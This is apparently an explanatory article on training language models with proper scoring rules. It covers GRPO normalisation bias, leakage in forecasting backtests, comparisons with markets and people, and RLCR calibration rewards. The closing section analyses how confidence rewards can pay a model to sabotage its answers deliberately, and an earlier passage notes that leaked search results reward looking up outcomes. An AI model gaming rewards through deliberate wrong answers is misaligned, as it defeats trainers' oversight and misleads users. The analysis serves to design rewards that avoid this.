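Now the 90% forecast has the highest average advantage, even though the true probability is still 70%. The rewards of these forecasts vary more on dry days, when the exaggerated forecast does badly, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages more on dry days than on wet ones. Because the divisor depends on the outcome, it changes the forecaster's best report, as happens with meteorologists' skill scores.

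A short calculation shows how far the best report moves. Suppose all the rollouts report something close to r. A report slightly above r, by an amount d, earns about S′(r, 1) × d more if it rains and S′(r, 0) × d more if it stays dry, where S′ is the rate at which the payment changes as the report rises. The standard deviation of the rewards is then the standard deviation of the reports multiplied by the size of S′(r, 1) or S′(r, 0). Dividing by it changes the weights on the two outcomes from p and 1 − p to

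p / |S′(r, 1)| and (1 − p) / |S′(r, 0)|

apart from a common factor. Under any smooth strictly proper rule, the two rates must balance for a forecaster who believes r, which means that |S′(r, 0)| is r/(1 − r) times as large as |S′(r, 1)|. (At 70%, this is the ratio of 7 to 3 from the earlier section.) The training therefore favours reports near a shifted target t, where

t / (1 − t) = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / (1 − r)]

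The target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. If the true probability is 70% and the model already predicts about 70%, the target's odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.44, a probability of about 84.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model doesn't stay calibrated.

Once the model reports 84.5%, the target rises to 92.7%, and once it reports 92.7%, the target rises to 96.7%. In practice the model moves only slightly towards the target at each step, but the target is always higher than the current report, so the reports drift towards 100%. For events with a true probability below 50%, they drift towards 0%. When the true probability is exactly 50%, the target equals whatever the model already reports, so training doesn't correct a wrong report.

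We can also see this in the rewards themselves. After the division, a slightly higher report gains as much on a wet day as it loses on a dry one, whatever r is, which is the defining feature of the linear score. Close to the model's current forecast, the division turns every smooth proper rule into the improper linear score, under which a forecaster with a 70% belief does best by reporting 100%. With only two rollouts, this is exact however far apart they are. The one closer to the outcome always gets +1 and the other −1, regardless of the size of the errors.

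For larger groups, the formula for t is a first-order approximation that assumes a large group and reports that are close together. It also ignores the small constant that programs add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Ye and colleagues used 0.000001, which is negligible unless the rollouts agree almost perfectly. The approximation is good even in the example, which has only three rollouts that are far apart. The standard deviations there give a target of 84.3%.

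The bias isn't always present at the start of training. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) calculated the advantages for a model that was equally likely to report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. The rewards varied equally under both outcomes, so the division introduced almost no bias. As the reports concentrated around 70%, the division began to favour overconfident ones, and the bias grew as the reports became more extreme.

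### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec then tested four methods with a logarithmic reward. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own probability of a "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 100%. A very simple model had to learn which percentage to report for each category. With standard GRPO, it learned to report 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for GRPO without the division.

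The formula predicts almost exactly this error. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, events with probabilities above 50% happen 75% of the time on average, which is 24 percentage points less than the 99% the model reports.

In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-4B, predicted the results of real laboratory work. Biologists had turned down the activity of about 2,000 different genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed in each cell. The model had to estimate the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given group of other genes. These are the results for genes that it hadn't seen in training, alongside those for the artificial questions:

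| Method | ECE, artificial questions | Accuracy, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy, measured as how often the outcome was on the same side of 50% as the forecast, hardly changed, because a forecast that drifts towards 0% or 100% stays on the same side. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. The model also became worse at ranking events by likelihood. On the artificial questions, the chance that a random question that resolved "yes" had a higher forecast than a random one that resolved "no" fell from 82% to 75%, because a model that forecasts 99% for everything above 50% no longer distinguishes a 60% event from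 a 90% one.

In the gene experiment, Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late version of the model to see what standard GRPO converges to. Its score on validation questions had begun to fall early in training, so a developer who stopped at the best score would have ended up with a less overconfident model.

Programs that use GRPO often make several updates from the same rollouts and clip them, which limits how much each update can change the model. The artificial experiment also varied the number of updates and the strictness of the clipping to check whether this feature could be responsible. These changes made almost no difference to calibration.

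### Several outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In a large group of rollouts, the target for outcome k becomes

target(k) ∝ p(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where p(k) is the true probability, σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if k happens, and ε is the small constant. The target equals the true probabilities only if all the standard deviations are the same. If the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, the division makes forecasts overconfident. Otherwise it can flatten them or move probability from one outcome to another.

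A small example shows how flattening can happen. Suppose the true probabilities are 45% for rain, 30% for snow and 25% for neither. One rollout gives 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives 40%, 30% and 30%. They are equally far from the true probabilities, so both have an expected Brier loss of 0.65. The first scores better when it rains, which happens 45% of the time, and the second scores better the other 55% of the time. After the division, the rollout with the better score always gets +1 and the other gets −1, so training favours the second rollout, which is less confident about the most likely outcome.

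To measure the effect on real events, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with and without the division. They did this once with a Brier reward and once with a logarithmic one, keeping everything else the same. After 39 steps, the Brier losses on the test events (on the scale from 0 to 2) were:

| Reward | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
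| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Both runs with the division ended with a higher loss than the untrained model's 0.731. The differences in how often the outcome rated most likely was correct were not statistically significant. Most of the damage was to calibration, and in these runs the models became overconfident.

Part of the gap in the first row comes from unusable forecasts, each of which received the worst possible loss of 2. With the Brier reward, 121 of the 3,188 test forecasts were unusable with the division, compared with 3 without it. Excluding them shrinks the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. The logarithmic runs are better evidence about the probabilities themselves, because they had only 10 and 13 unusable forecasts, and their gap stays at about 0.09 when those are excluded. Each reward has only one pair of runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary if the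 training were repeated, but the forecasts were worse with the division in both pairs.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same pattern on Polymarket questions. After standard GRPO training, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the ranges 0–10% and 90–100%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the forecasts after standard training were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when the model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance, its output described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then gave a forecast of 0.

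These shares fit the theory, and Turtel and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the division shrinks the rare large losses that should discourage overconfidence. But the shares don't measure calibration, since some events are almost certain and a model that avoids extreme forecasts can be underconfident.

Related work on a model's confidence in its own answers has also dropped the division. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) leaves it out on the grounds that it can magnify small differences in a Brier reward and make training unstable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing it raised scores for faithful expression of uncertainty by an average of 0.06. In that setting, one rollout's answer can be right while another's is wrong, so the formula for t, which assumes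 a shared outcome, doesn't apply directly.

### What the division is for

The division keeps updates at a similar size from one question to the next by magnifying the differences between rollouts' rewards when they are similar and shrinking them when they vary widely. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that this works like an automatic adjustment of the step size, and describes a trade-off in which removing the division can improve calibration but slow training. On a maths problem with a fixed answer, the division doesn't change which answer is best.

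Removing the division can also cause problems. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained without it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for this and trained on a larger set of questions. Gibberish then became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts fell in the two extreme ranges.

Removing the division can also stop a model from learning when the trainer adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model had to call software tools correctly and put its answers in the right format. The model used the right format 76% of the time with standard GRPO and never without the division. Forecasting rewards often include a penalty for bad format too, so the same problem could arise there, but Ye and colleagues trained models without the division and got hardly any unusable forecasts.

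The GDPO paper proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them up. For a forecasting model, this would be safe for the format reward, which doesn't depend on the event, but would bring the bias back if applied to the forecasting score.

A trainer who wants updates of a similar size can choose a divisor that doesn't depend on the outcome. One option is to divide every reward in a large batch by the same number, such as the batch's standard deviation, which any single outcome hardly affects. For yes/no questions, the trainer can also adjust each question separately. Because the rollouts can't influence the event, the trainer can compute the reward each would have received under the other outcome, then divide by the average of the standard deviations for the two outcomes. In the three-rollout example, that average is 0.16 whether or not it rains. The average advantages are then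 −0.08, +0.16 and −0.08, so the honest report again has the highest average advantage.

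## What have models learned from events they could not influence?

Since 2025, researchers have used proper scoring rules to train language models on thousands of real events. In the six main studies, the models forecast better after training, largely because their probabilities became more realistic. Wherever the researchers compared a trained model with a prediction market, the market was more accurate. How much of the improvement is genuine depends on the design of the questions, because researchers can easily reveal the answers by accident.

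### Rebuilding the past

Many rewards for forecasting open questions would take weeks or months to arrive, so most researchers use questions that have already resolved and try to give the model only what a forecaster could have known before they resolved. The model can't influence these events, but their outcomes can leak to it. Xu et al. divide leakage into two kinds. In parametric leakage, the outcome was in the model's training text, so the model may have memorized it. In feature leakage, the outcome is in the evidence provided with the question.

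To prevent parametric leakage, researchers choose questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. A stated cutoff can be wrong, so using the model's release date is safer. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, released on July 28, 2025, only on forecasts dated August 1, 2025 or later. Researchers can also check for leakage by asking for forecasts without supplying any evidence. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *FORECASTGYM* with five models, one of which was released after the questions had resolved. All five did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so they showed no sign of remembering the outcomes.

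Feature leakage is harder to prevent. The usual tool is a search engine's date filter, which is supposed to return only pages published before the forecast date. To test these filters, Tao and colleagues recorded in September 2026 what four search services returned for prediction-market questions that were still open. After the questions settled, they reran some of the searches for 60 of them, with the filters set to the original date. The filtered results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions on the search service Exa, 60% on Tavily and 43% on Serper. One reason is that a page can keep its old date while its content changes, as when a sports site replaces its preview of a game with the final score.

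Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier loss of 0.224 on these questions when it used search results recorded live. With filtered results, its loss fell to 0.137 on Tavily and 0.080 on Exa. The market's loss on the full set of questions was 0.176. The filtered tests alone would make the model look far better than the market, mostly because the filtered results contained the answers.

Leakage probably does even more harm in training. If searches often turn up the outcome, the model earns the most reward by searching for it and then reporting 0% or 100%. The model then learns to put too much trust in whatever it finds, even on open questions, where there is no outcome to find.

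Afifi and colleagues put every search result through three filters. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and individual lines dated after the forecast, and used another model, Claude Haiku, to check whether each remaining result leaked information about the outcome. Such strict filtering can leave the trained model with almost no recent evidence. In one published transcript, it forecast on June 11, 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. The filter rejected two pages the model tried to open, and the remaining results were mostly about the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018, along with an article from August 2024. The model still earned a high reward, because it reported 20% and no meeting took place.

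### Which questions, and in what order

Choosing only resolved questions can bias a test even if no evidence leaks. Suppose 100 questions open on January 1, each about whether a different minister will resign by December 31. Each minister has a 40% chance of resigning, spread evenly over the year. A researcher who collects the resolved questions at the end of March will find about ten, all "yes", because a "no" can't resolve until December 31. A forecaster who said 100% every time would get a perfect score on this sample.

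Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions that were due to close before they assembled the data. Mantic needs to take similar care, because all of its training questions are about whether an event will occur before a given date.

Showing the model the same question twice causes a different problem. The first time, it can't know the outcome, so only better judgement raises its average reward. The update then makes reports close to the outcome more likely for that question. If the question is repeated, the model can get a higher reward by recognising it than by weighing the evidence. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they repeated questions, and wrote that the model "learns the future". They therefore showed each question once, in chronological order.

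A training question can also reveal the answer to a different test question. A model trained on a question about a prime minister's November budget has reason to think that she survived the confidence vote in June. Testing only on later events prevents this. *FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of past Polymarket events and dated news that splits whole events by date. Training events open and close before March 2026 and test events open and close from March to May, so no event can appear in both sets.

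Mantic trained its model on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on questions from the second quarter of 2025, according to its post for Thinking Machines. Some of the model's rewards therefore depended on events after the test period, which gave it an advantage over the models it competed against. The advantage may be small, but nobody has measured it.

### The studies

The two other studies are by Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, and by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*. The six set-ups were as follows:

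| Study | Model | Training questions | Reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated by software | Brier | Headlines supplied |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated from news | Logarithmic | News supplied |
| Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000, generated by software | Brier | Research summary supplied |
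| *FutureWorld* | Three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 500 a day for 8 days | Brier | Live web search |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 from Polymarket | Brier | Filtered web search |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events from Polymarket | Brier | Search of dated news |

At least four of the six left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have pushed the models towards overconfidence.

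Many of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Three of the five researchers on the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, as do all four on *Future-as-Label*. The company owns the software that generated the artificial questions. Thinking Machines, which published Mantic's post, supplies the training tool that Mantic used. Afifi and colleagues all work for Future Principle. Ye and colleagues are at Georgia Tech and Amazon, and Han and colleagues are at Chinese universities and research institutes.

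### Results with supplied evidence

Turtel and colleagues tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 1,265 questions. Its Brier loss was 0.190, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.178 to 0.203. Before training, the model scored 0.215. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151. Training therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market.

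The model's lead over o1 was statistically significant, but its score of 0.190 came from combining seven forecasts for each question. A second model, trained on the same questions with a version of GRPO, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not significant. It is safer to conclude that training taught a small model to forecast as well as o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger.

*Future-as-Label* reports a larger gain. On 293 questions written by people for Metaculus, training lowered the model's loss from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family and more than seven times its size, scored 0.211 without the training. On 500 questions generated by the same software as the training set, the loss fell from 0.243 to 0.198. Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the outcomes by reading later news. It was not shown the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise but the trained model cannot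 exploit them.

This gain is large partly because the initial loss was high. A loss of 0.247 is barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every question, and a model can improve on that without learning anything about particular events. For example, if 20% of questions resolve "yes", a constant forecast of 20% has a loss of 0.16. *Future-as-Label* doesn't compare its model with such a constant forecast.

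Mantic does make that comparison. It used Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes", and a forecaster who said 18.8% every time would have scored 22.3. The untrained gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6 and the trained one 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Training raised the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. The post gives no confidence intervals, so the lead over Gemini could easily be luck.

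Mantic also trained the model without the prepared research or the tools that help it turn scenarios into a probability. Its score rose by 3 points instead of 7, and never reached the untrained model's score with the research and tools. But the trained model's errors differed from those of other models. The best mix of five forecasts for the test questions included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

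### Learning from tomorrow's news

*FutureWorld* is the only one of the six studies that trained models on events that were still open. Each evening, the system gave the models 500 questions expected to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The models had to search the web at least once before forecasting. The next evening, the system looked up the outcomes, computed the Brier rewards and updated the models.

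The outcome can't leak in this design because it doesn't exist yet. But over five days of observation, the system couldn't find the outcome in time for about 36% of the questions and discarded them. Eight days of training therefore supplied only about 2,600 outcomes. Han and colleagues also didn't block prediction-market sites, so the models may partly have learned to look up the odds.

After the eight days, Han and colleagues tested each day's version of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier loss and calibration generally improved from day to day in all three models. The trained models also did better on questions in other formats, such as predicting a price, although they had trained only on yes/no questions. The models made all their test forecasts on one day, and events in the same news cycle can share a cause, so the 500 questions provide less evidence than 500 independent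 questions would.

### Results when the model searches the past

The model that Afifi and colleagues trained to do its own research was about as accurate overall as Claude Opus 4.5. On the 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%, its loss was slightly lower, at 0.274 against 0.281. Both models did worse on these questions than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have had a loss of 0.25, and worse than the market, which had a loss of 0.232.

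Other changes were clearer. The model gave forecasts for 79% of the questions before training and nearly all of them afterwards. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues interpret the drop in searches as better discipline, since the trained model repeats fewer failed searches. The model may also have learned that searching through such strict filters seldom finds anything useful.

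Ye and colleagues got a larger improvement with AlphaBet. On the scale from 0 to 2, the Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. On a second set of questions, from the FutureX benchmark, the loss fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These results put GLM-4.5-Air close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose losses were 0.624 and 0.497.

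AlphaBet forecasts each training event on about four dates, using the news available on each. The extra dates add no new outcomes, but they let the model train on the same event with more and less evidence. A version trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The benefit of the extra dates was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, and fell to 0.017 for those made within three days of the end.

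Learning to forecast from supplied evidence doesn't necessarily teach a model to search. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, a method that trains models on questions generated from news, with relevant articles supplied. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, then let the model search for itself. The model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its loss was 0.765, slightly worse than before training, though on FutureX its loss fell from 0.612 to 0.583.

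### What improved?

A forecaster can lower her loss by finding better evidence, separating likely events from unlikely ones more sharply, or correcting probabilities that are generally too high or too extreme. Correcting them requires the least knowledge of the world and accounts for much of the improvement.

We can use the calibration error to estimate how much of the gain a simple correction could have achieved. If forecasts in some bin are 20 points too high on average, lowering all of them by 20 points reduces the Brier loss in that bin by 0.2², or 0.04. Before training, the *Future-as-Label* model had an expected calibration error of 0.218 on the Metaculus questions. Correcting every bin would therefore have reduced its loss by at least 0.218² = 0.047, from 0.247 to 0.200 or lower. Training reduced it to 0.179. The correction could have achieved about two thirds of that gain, although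 the comparison is unfair because the correction relies on knowing the outcomes.

Ye and colleagues tested the sources of improvement more directly, by swapping the evidence. They collected the articles that the model had found before training and those it found afterwards. Then they gave each set to several models, which had to forecast from the articles without searching. They also asked for forecasts without any articles. These are the Brier losses, on the scale from 0 to 2:

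| Who makes the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. Claude and GPT-5.6 Terra were not involved in the training, so the articles must be more useful in general. But given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from how it used the evidence.

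Even without any articles, the trained model's loss was 0.035 lower, more than half of that 0.06. The untrained model's loss was 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from giving every option the same probability. The trained model's loss was about the same as that 0.771, so it seems to have learned not to make confident predictions when it has no relevant information. The remaining 0.025 or so suggests that it also learned to draw better conclusions from the articles.

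Better searches mattered less than we might have expected from the satellite example, in which a forecaster gained most by looking at decisive evidence. The untrained model already found many useful articles, which reduced its loss by 0.10 compared with having none. This left less for better searches to add.

These gains add up to 0.074, while the full improvement was 0.105. Most of the difference arises because the untrained model scored 0.731 when it searched for itself but 0.702 when it was given the articles it had found. The trained model did equally well either way. Training apparently fixed something that went wrong during the search, but the test doesn't show what.

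### How the models compare with markets

Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies use questions of different difficulty. Afifi and colleagues, for example, left out every question that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. Comparing a model's loss with the market's on the same questions is more informative. *Forecast-Dojo* reports that the market's loss was 0.498 on the events that Ye and colleagues used to test AlphaBet. Training therefore closed a little under half of the gap between GLM-4.5-Air and the market. The best of the 12 models that *Forecast-Dojo* tested on the same events scored 0.546.

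The newest live evidence is similar, with models forecasting less accurately than the market. Tao and colleagues gave five general-purpose models search results recorded while the questions were open, with market prices removed. On each question's last forecast, the models' losses ranged from 0.208 to 0.244, while the market's was 0.176. Chai and colleagues found a larger gap on another live benchmark, where GPT-5.5's loss was 0.071 higher than the market's.

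In the test by Tao and colleagues, the average of four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but only about half as good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Almost all of the gap came from questions outside ordinary sports betting. Tao and colleagues had Gemini examine the cases where the models did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't seen as to information they had misread. Gemini already knew the outcomes, which may have made the missing facts look more obvious than they were.

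In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market probability that it would sell more than 50,000 was 99%, and it sold 61,000. In another case, the models had the relevant fact, that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships in a week, but still misjudged the chance that more than 225 would pass. Three of the four models gave a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%.

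A reward based on outcomes can teach a model to read the canal's limits correctly, but no reward can supply sales figures that the model's search tools don't find. Switching the search service changed Gemini's loss by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models in the main comparison.

Models do much better when they can see the market price. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the price, losses ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Seeing the price reduced the leading commercial models' losses by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect the study measured. Under a proper rule, copying the price is sensible for a forecaster who knows nothing that the market doesn't, but the resulting score is a poor measure of the forecaster's own skill.

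### How the models compare with people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made the best-known claim that AI has caught up with expert forecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for different questions, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

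Half of the benchmark's question types come from prediction platforms, and the systems receive the current market price with those questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores for 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, nor did the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment also has an interest in the matter, because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

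Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same open questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

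In September 2026 an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning a single contest among hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, but the result fits the trend in Wilson's results. That trend has persuaded some sceptics, including de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

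### Where past and live tests disagree

The live successes provide little evidence about proper scoring rules as training rewards. Cassi AI's system searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic's entry beat most professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup in the fall of 2025, but it used ordinary commercial models with no training specific to forecasting. Among the six training studies, only *FutureWorld* tested its models on open questions, and those models were very small.

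Chai and colleagues tested trained models live, and their best result was close to the market's. However, they had trained the models with rewards based on a judge's scores instead of on outcomes.

Past and live tests also give different results on whether a model can make money. Turtel and colleagues simulated betting one share on each of their past questions, paying one cent above the market price to allow for costs. The trained model made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A model's forecasts can be less accurate than the market's overall and still contain information that the price does not reflect.

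Tao and colleagues found no such advantage with evidence recorded live. They bet a dollar whenever a model disagreed with the market price by more than five points. Every model lost money when its bets were sold at the next round of data collection, and holding them until the questions settled reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. The models and markets were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. Turtel and colleagues had another model screen their test evidence for leakage, but a small amount that got through would be enough to produce a profit on past questions that disappears on live ones.

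Some AI traders report profits. The Hindustan Times describes a company whose $100,000 Kalshi portfolio has grown by 6% since June, and a developer at Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return is the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but with so many people trading, a few would get very high returns by luck alone.

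## Is a model's own correctness an event it cannot influence?

Researchers also use proper scoring rules to train a model to say how likely its own answer is to be right. A model might solve a maths problem, answer "12" and add that it is 80% confident. A program then checks the answer and scores the 80% as if it were a forecast of rain. But the model chose the answer, so unlike a rain forecaster, it can influence the event it is predicting.

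Once the model has written "12", the no-influence condition holds, because the confidence it then reports can't change whether 12 is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the answer's objective probability of being right is by then either 0 or 100%. But a model with limited information and computing time can still be unsure which. If the best estimate it can work out is 40%, reporting 40% gives it the highest expected score under any strictly proper rule.

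A model can influence its own correctness while it is still choosing its answer, because it can always choose a wrong answer even if it cannot find a right one.

### How a wrong answer can pay

Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 40% chance of being right. If the reward is the Brier score alone and the model reports 40%, its expected reward is −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0%, its reward is 0. Even an answer with a 99% chance of being right has an expected reward slightly below zero, so the model does best by answering every question wrongly unless it is certain of the right answer. Like the share-price analyst, it gains by making the event more predictable, but it has far more influence over the outcome than she does.

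The trainer can fix this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The 40% answer now earns 0.16 and "banana" still earns 0. A bonus for the outcome does no harm here, because the trainer wants the model to use its influence to get the answer right.

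The same bonus isn't enough for the logarithmic score. The 40% answer then earns 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, so "banana" still beats it. These are the expected rewards for honest confidence under the three schemes:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 if right | Logarithmic score plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
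| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The convex curve G from earlier shows how large the bonus must be. If a right answer earns a bonus of λ, the expected reward for honest confidence is G(p) + λp, and its slope is

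λ + S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)

A better answer always raises the expected reward if this slope is never negative. Since G is convex, the slope is lowest at p = 0. For the Brier score it is λ − 1 there, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is minus infinity, so no finite bonus is enough, but a large one shrinks the problem. With a bonus of 10, sabotage raises the expected reward only for answers with less than about a 0.01% chance of being right.

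### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. Their main theorem is that this reward has the two properties derived above. For any answer, the best confidence to state is the honest one, and among answers with honest confidence, the best is the one most likely to be right. They also prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if the bonus for a right answer is large enough.

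The second property assumes that the model's confidence is already honest. If it reports c for an answer with a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

c(2p − c)

which is negative whenever c is more than twice p. A model that is right 40% of the time but always says 90% averages −0.09, so it would do better by giving up. This was roughly the situation when training began. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the untrained model was right 39.7% of the time and had a Brier loss of 0.53. Its average reward was therefore about −0.13, and a model that answered "banana" to everything with 0% confidence would have beaten it. Training didn't find that strategy. By the end, the average reward was about 0.41.

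Under the formula, a model that reports 0% gets no extra reward for a right answer, because the penalty for underconfidence cancels the bonus. A model that had learned to report 0% for everything would therefore have no incentive to answer well.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing for confidence. They repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems:

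| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The fall in calibration error is large, but the RLCR model would also have had an ECE near zero if it had said "62%" after every HotpotQA answer. Its Brier loss would then have been 0.235, only a little worse than its actual loss of 0.21. The model did learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones somewhat. It gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, whereas the model trained only on correctness did no better than chance.

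Both the reward and the written analysis of uncertainty improved calibration, but the reward improved it more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

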